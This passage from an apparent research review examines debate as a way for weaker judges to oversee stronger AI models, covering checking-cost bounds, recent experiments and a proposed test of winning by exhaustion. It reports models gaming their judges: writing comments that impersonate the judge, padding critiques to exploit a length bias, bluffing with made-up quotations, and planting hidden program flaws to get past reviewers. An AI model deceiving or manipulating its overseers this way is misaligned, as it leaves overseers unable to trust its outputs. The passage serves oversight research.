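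Random mistakes by the judge have the same effect. The protocol therefore works best when Alice's and the judge's error rates are both well below 1/ρ^d. That may be realistic for shallow, robust arguments, where a lie shows up in one debate out of 30, but such low error rates become much harder to achieve as arguments get deeper.

### Why other protocols can't do better

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can check such arguments with substantially less work if human judgment is a black box that the parties can only query.

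In the proof, an honest Bob and the judge together form a checker. The checker sees the entire argument and can question Alice for as long as it likes. Only its queries about human judgment are counted, including any that Bob makes on his own.

Suppose the argument is that 50 of 99 papers support a claim, and the checker looks at ten papers. Its chances of looking at each of the 50 add up to at most 10, so at least one of them has a 20% chance or less of being checked. Now suppose a second judge agrees with the first about everything except that paper. By the second judge's count, only 49 papers support the claim, which is no longer a majority. But at least 80% of the time, the checker never asks about that paper, so it sees the same answers and reaches the same verdict as it would with the first judge.

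Fragility multiplies from one round to the next. If every split has a ρ of at least 4, five levels of splits have a combined fractional block sensitivity of at least 1,024. With d levels, a checker that makes m queries therefore has at most an m/ρ^d chance of giving different verdicts for two such judges. To be right 90% of the time under both, it needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d queries, or 820 in this example. The new protocol needs about that many, multiplied by a modest factor for greater reliability.

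This doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, in which a person may answer only one question. Bob's own predictions of human judgment also count as queries, and in that protocol he must make one for every end point that depends on human judgment.

The limit applies to checking a given argument whose end points are all different questions, but Alice may find a more robust argument for the same claim, which would be easier to check. Li and colleagues also leave open whether a protocol could do better by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or by exploiting the limits on her computation.

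Another possibility is to let the checker read the rules of a computation instead of treating it as a black box. Classical results in computer science show that the checker can then verify far more with a single untrusted prover. Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods would work for human judgment, because they would require reading the "code" by which people form opinions.

Chen and colleagues show that false answers would be much easier to catch if the judge's answers followed a simple mathematical pattern, a polynomial of low degree. Suppose an AI has to commit to a polynomial of its own that it claims gives the same answers. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different polynomials of degree 1,000 meet at no more than 1,000 points. So if the AI's polynomial gives even one false answer, it differs from the real one almost everywhere, and the checker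 can expose it with a single question about a random point.

The method could work for a database, because a program can extend the stored entries to a polynomial and evaluate it at any point. But a human judge can answer only meaningful questions, and almost none of the points on such a polynomial correspond to a meaningful question.

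## Experiments with language models of unequal strength

Theorems about debate assume that players choose their best strategies. Experiments with language models show how real debaters and judges behave, but most vary only the gap between the debaters and the judge. Copies of one model usually play both sides, so the liar is no stronger than its opponent.

A dishonest AI could win by being more persuasive, by being more capable, or by making the honest side's work take more resources. Only the last is a win by exhaustion, and researchers have tested it least.

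### The 2024 studies

In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts that stronger debaters helped weaker judges, and that optimizing the debaters for persuasiveness helped too. Some of the gain probably came from debaters quoting text the judge couldn't see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the gain shrinks when the judge can also read the passage.

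Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. They found smaller gains over consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. When the debaters had no hidden text to quote, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges' accuracy rose by four percentage points after models practiced debating against themselves. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this work, one of the researchers said that debate was the only method they tested in which stronger debaters made judges significantly more accurate.

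In this research both debaters improved together. Practice in persuasion can evidently help the honest debater more than the dishonest one when both get it, but we can't infer from this what happens when only the dishonest debater practices.

### A more persuasive liar

Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known technologies, each defending an assigned statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Across five experiments, 507 people acted as judges. In the basic debate, the share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after. Accuracy was almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after, when judges heard instead from a consultant, who defended the truth in some sessions and the falsehood in others.

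Debate helped these people, but 42% of them still chose the false statement afterward. Model judges were less consistent:

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 wasn't statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B did slightly worse than a coin toss after reading both sides.

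These experiments may underestimate a determined liar, because they tell a model to defend a statement it may not believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that on subjective questions, models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. A model that has learned to lie well might not have this handicap.

Models can learn to persuade during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems as Alice and criticized them as Bob. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

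Without Bob, Alice learned to manipulate the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or Bob. Her reward rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the true answers determined her reward.

But Bob could manipulate the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favored long arguments. Since Alice was right more often than not, Bob must have beaten many correct solutions. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. They think that without such limits, debate training probably leads to manipulation of the judge by default.

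They also tested how hard it is for a critic to win honestly. They used the true answers to train Bob to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and he learned to do this accurately. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. An honest critic may therefore be able to recognize a wrong solution but still need a lot of training to convince a weak judge that it is wrong.

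### A more capable liar

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the gap in ability between the judge and the debaters affects the result. They used Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games out of eleven. In their debate experiment, 13 models served as both judges and debaters over three rounds, on 20 questions from each of four datasets.

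On three of the datasets, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On the fourth, neither the judge's ability nor the debaters' made much difference. These results are encouraging for oversight, but they provide little evidence about a liar who is stronger than the honest side, because when the dishonest debater was more capable, the honest one was too.

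Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead of the overseer, allowing for a chain of intermediate models that each oversee the next. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other games. However, a debate judge can be right half the time by flipping a coin, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The estimates for a 400-point gap are extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest models in the debate experiment were only 274 points apart.

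Another game is closer to a search for a hidden flaw. An attacker altered a program so that it passed its usual tests but failed on one secret input, and a reviewer had to decide whether someone had tampered with it. More capable attackers won more often, but only because more of their alterations worked. When an alteration worked, the attacker's ability made no difference to the reviewer's chance of noticing it. Engels and colleagues caution that many of these alterations would be obvious to a person, so the result may not apply to subtler ones.

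Elasky and colleagues studied when a capable critic helps a weaker judge. One copy of a model proposed a solution to one of 976 programming problems or 120 visual puzzles, and another copy agreed or disagreed with it. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored judges on how well they recognized both correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who always accepted the solution would score badly.

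| Debater | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +7 to +14 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +16 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | Not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | Not significant |

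The baseline is consultancy, and the first row gives a range because the judge was given two prompts. A second consultant didn't produce the same gain on the programming problems, so the improvement there came from criticism, not just from more computation.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarizing them. In a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge gpt-oss-20B did its own checking 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one.

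This rule is plausible but not established, because it rests on only five pairings. The proposers were trying to solve the problems, so their errors were honest mistakes. A liar who chose errors that the critic was bad at spotting would presumably do better.

### Giving each side a different number of attempts

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) came closest to varying the two sides' budgets separately. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, scored the debates. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if, for example, the proposer picked the best of ten solutions but the critic made only one attempt. The debaters cost about $500 per question and the judge about $3.

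The experiments used 28 questions on coding, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the coding questions, when there was no critic, extra attempts helped the proposer win more often but made it less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Letting the critic pick the strongest of ten critiques made almost no further difference to the proposer's accuracy.

A proposer with ten times as many attempts as its critic seemed to gain no unfair advantage. But the critic with one attempt was less limited than it sounds, because the calculation uses the judge's average reaction to a whole pool of critiques. A follow-up found that this averaging had a large effect, while picking the harshest critiques usually had very little. The proposer also wasn't trying to deceive anyone, and the researchers say that their results can't settle whether a stronger critic helps.

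Results on individual questions show more clearly how much work refutation takes. On five of the ten coding questions, a stronger critic did help, because it could work out an input that would make the program fail. Working out such an input was at the limit of what Sonnet 4.6 could do. On another question, even the strongest critiques contained no working counterexample, and choosing among them made the proposer less accurate.

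One program used the formula NM(NM + N − 1) for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a network with N branches of length M. The formula correctly gives 20 for the question's example, where N and M are both 2. One critic tried several other cases and found no error, leaving the proposer with a 59% chance of winning. Another critic said that for N = 2 and M = 1 the formula gives 6 but the answer is 4, and the proposer's chance fell to zero.

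The formula is wrong, but the correct answer is 5. The walk starts in the middle of three points, reaches one end in one step, and then takes four more steps on average to reach the other end. The judge, which had to reply with a single word, accepted a sound conclusion based on faulty arithmetic. A dishonest critic might also use faulty arithmetic to win against a correct program.

To save money, Arcadia Alignment turned off the debaters' hidden reasoning. A critic then had to search for the flaw while writing its critique, and often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one. By then the judge distrusted it, so a shortage of computation can hurt an honest critic even if it eventually finds the error.

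### Tests of obfuscated arguments

None of these experiments used a deliberately obfuscated argument. Elasky and colleagues say that the problem doesn't directly apply to their short debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with such arguments. Guan and Hou trained models for it but didn't plant flaws or measure obfuscation.

Guan and Hou trained models with three and eight billion parameters in addition to their main one-billion-parameter model. The larger estimators' errors still fluctuated widely. In a sample debate between the trained three-billion-parameter models, the estimator gave almost every subclaim a probability near 50%, even though it could read the passage. The prover's subclaims also had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

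Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow to save computation, since even 120 rounds of training took four days for the largest model. Shallow debates leave out the long chains of dependent subclaims in which errors are hardest to find. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether a competent estimator would withstand a well-built obfuscated argument.

### How turn and word limits can hide exhaustion

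All these debates were short. Carro and colleagues allowed three turns of 100 words, partly to keep people's attention. Elasky and colleagues allowed two rounds of speeches. Arcadia Alignment allowed one critique and at most one rebuttal, each between one and three paragraphs long.

Word limits cap how much the honest side has to write, but they can make exhaustion look like persuasion. Suppose a liar uses 300 words to make 15 false claims of 20 words each, and refuting each one takes 60 words. An honest opponent with 300 words can answer only five of them. If the judge sides with the liar because ten claims remain unanswered, the honest side has lost because it ran out of space, but the data will contain only a wrong verdict.

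A word limit can also cut an honest rebuttal short. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* acknowledges that 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error. The limit applied to critiques and rebuttals but not to Alice's solution, so a critic might have to answer a long false solution in a short paragraph. But without the limit, Bob had exploited the judge's preference for long arguments. If developers had a judge that could handle longer critiques, using it would be better than limiting their length.

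Extra turns had mixed effects:

- In the debate training study, letting Alice reply to Bob helped when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Against this judge, Bob often bluffed and made up quotations. With the usual judge, the reply made no difference.
- Elasky and colleagues found that on the three pairings where a critic helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases.
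- In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, a rebuttal improved accuracy on coding and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs.

Each of these comparisons adds a fixed number of turns. None lets a debater keep raising new points for as long as its resources allow, or lets the dishonest side use resources freely to increase the amount the honest side needs.

### A direct test of exhaustion

To test exhaustion directly, researchers would measure how often the honest side wins at different ratios of the two sides' budgets, while keeping the judge's effort constant. Both sides should use the same model, so only their budgets differ. The budgets should include hidden reasoning, discarded drafts and tool use as well as visible words, because most of the work of finding an error may never appear in the transcript.

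Guan and Hou recommend tests with deep arguments, hidden flaws and parts that take different amounts of work to check. Factoring, as in the RSA-2048 example, would suit such tests because researchers can make the search for a factor as long as they like by choosing larger numbers.

The experiment could then run as follows:

1. Give the honest side a fixed budget, and the dishonest side a quarter of that amount, the same amount, or 4, 16 or 64 times as much.
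2. Let the dishonest side decide how many claims to make, how long to make them and how far to prolong the debate.
3. Show the judge only the final dispute, with the same word limit every time. Otherwise, a falling win rate could mean that the extra material had overwhelmed the judge and not the honest side.
4. Run the debates with the honest side defending true claims, and again with it attacking false ones, because completeness and soundness can fail separately.

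Detecting a drop in the honest side's win rate from 80% to 70% would take about 300 debates for each role at each ratio. With five ratios and two roles, that makes 3,000 debates.

Researchers could also measure the smallest budget with which the honest side wins 90% of the time. If that budget quadruples whenever the dishonest side's budget quadruples, the burden grows linearly. If it only doubles, the burden grows with the square root of the dishonest side's budget. If it stays the same, the protocol behaves as though it had an absolute burden bound, at least over the range tested.

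A liar with more resources might also win by writing more persuasive arguments. To find the cause of each loss, the researchers could replay the debate and tell the honest side where the planted flaw is. If the judge now rules correctly, the honest side originally lost because it lacked the resources to find the flaw. If the judge still rules for the liar, the liar is deceiving the judge, and giving the honest side more resources might not help.
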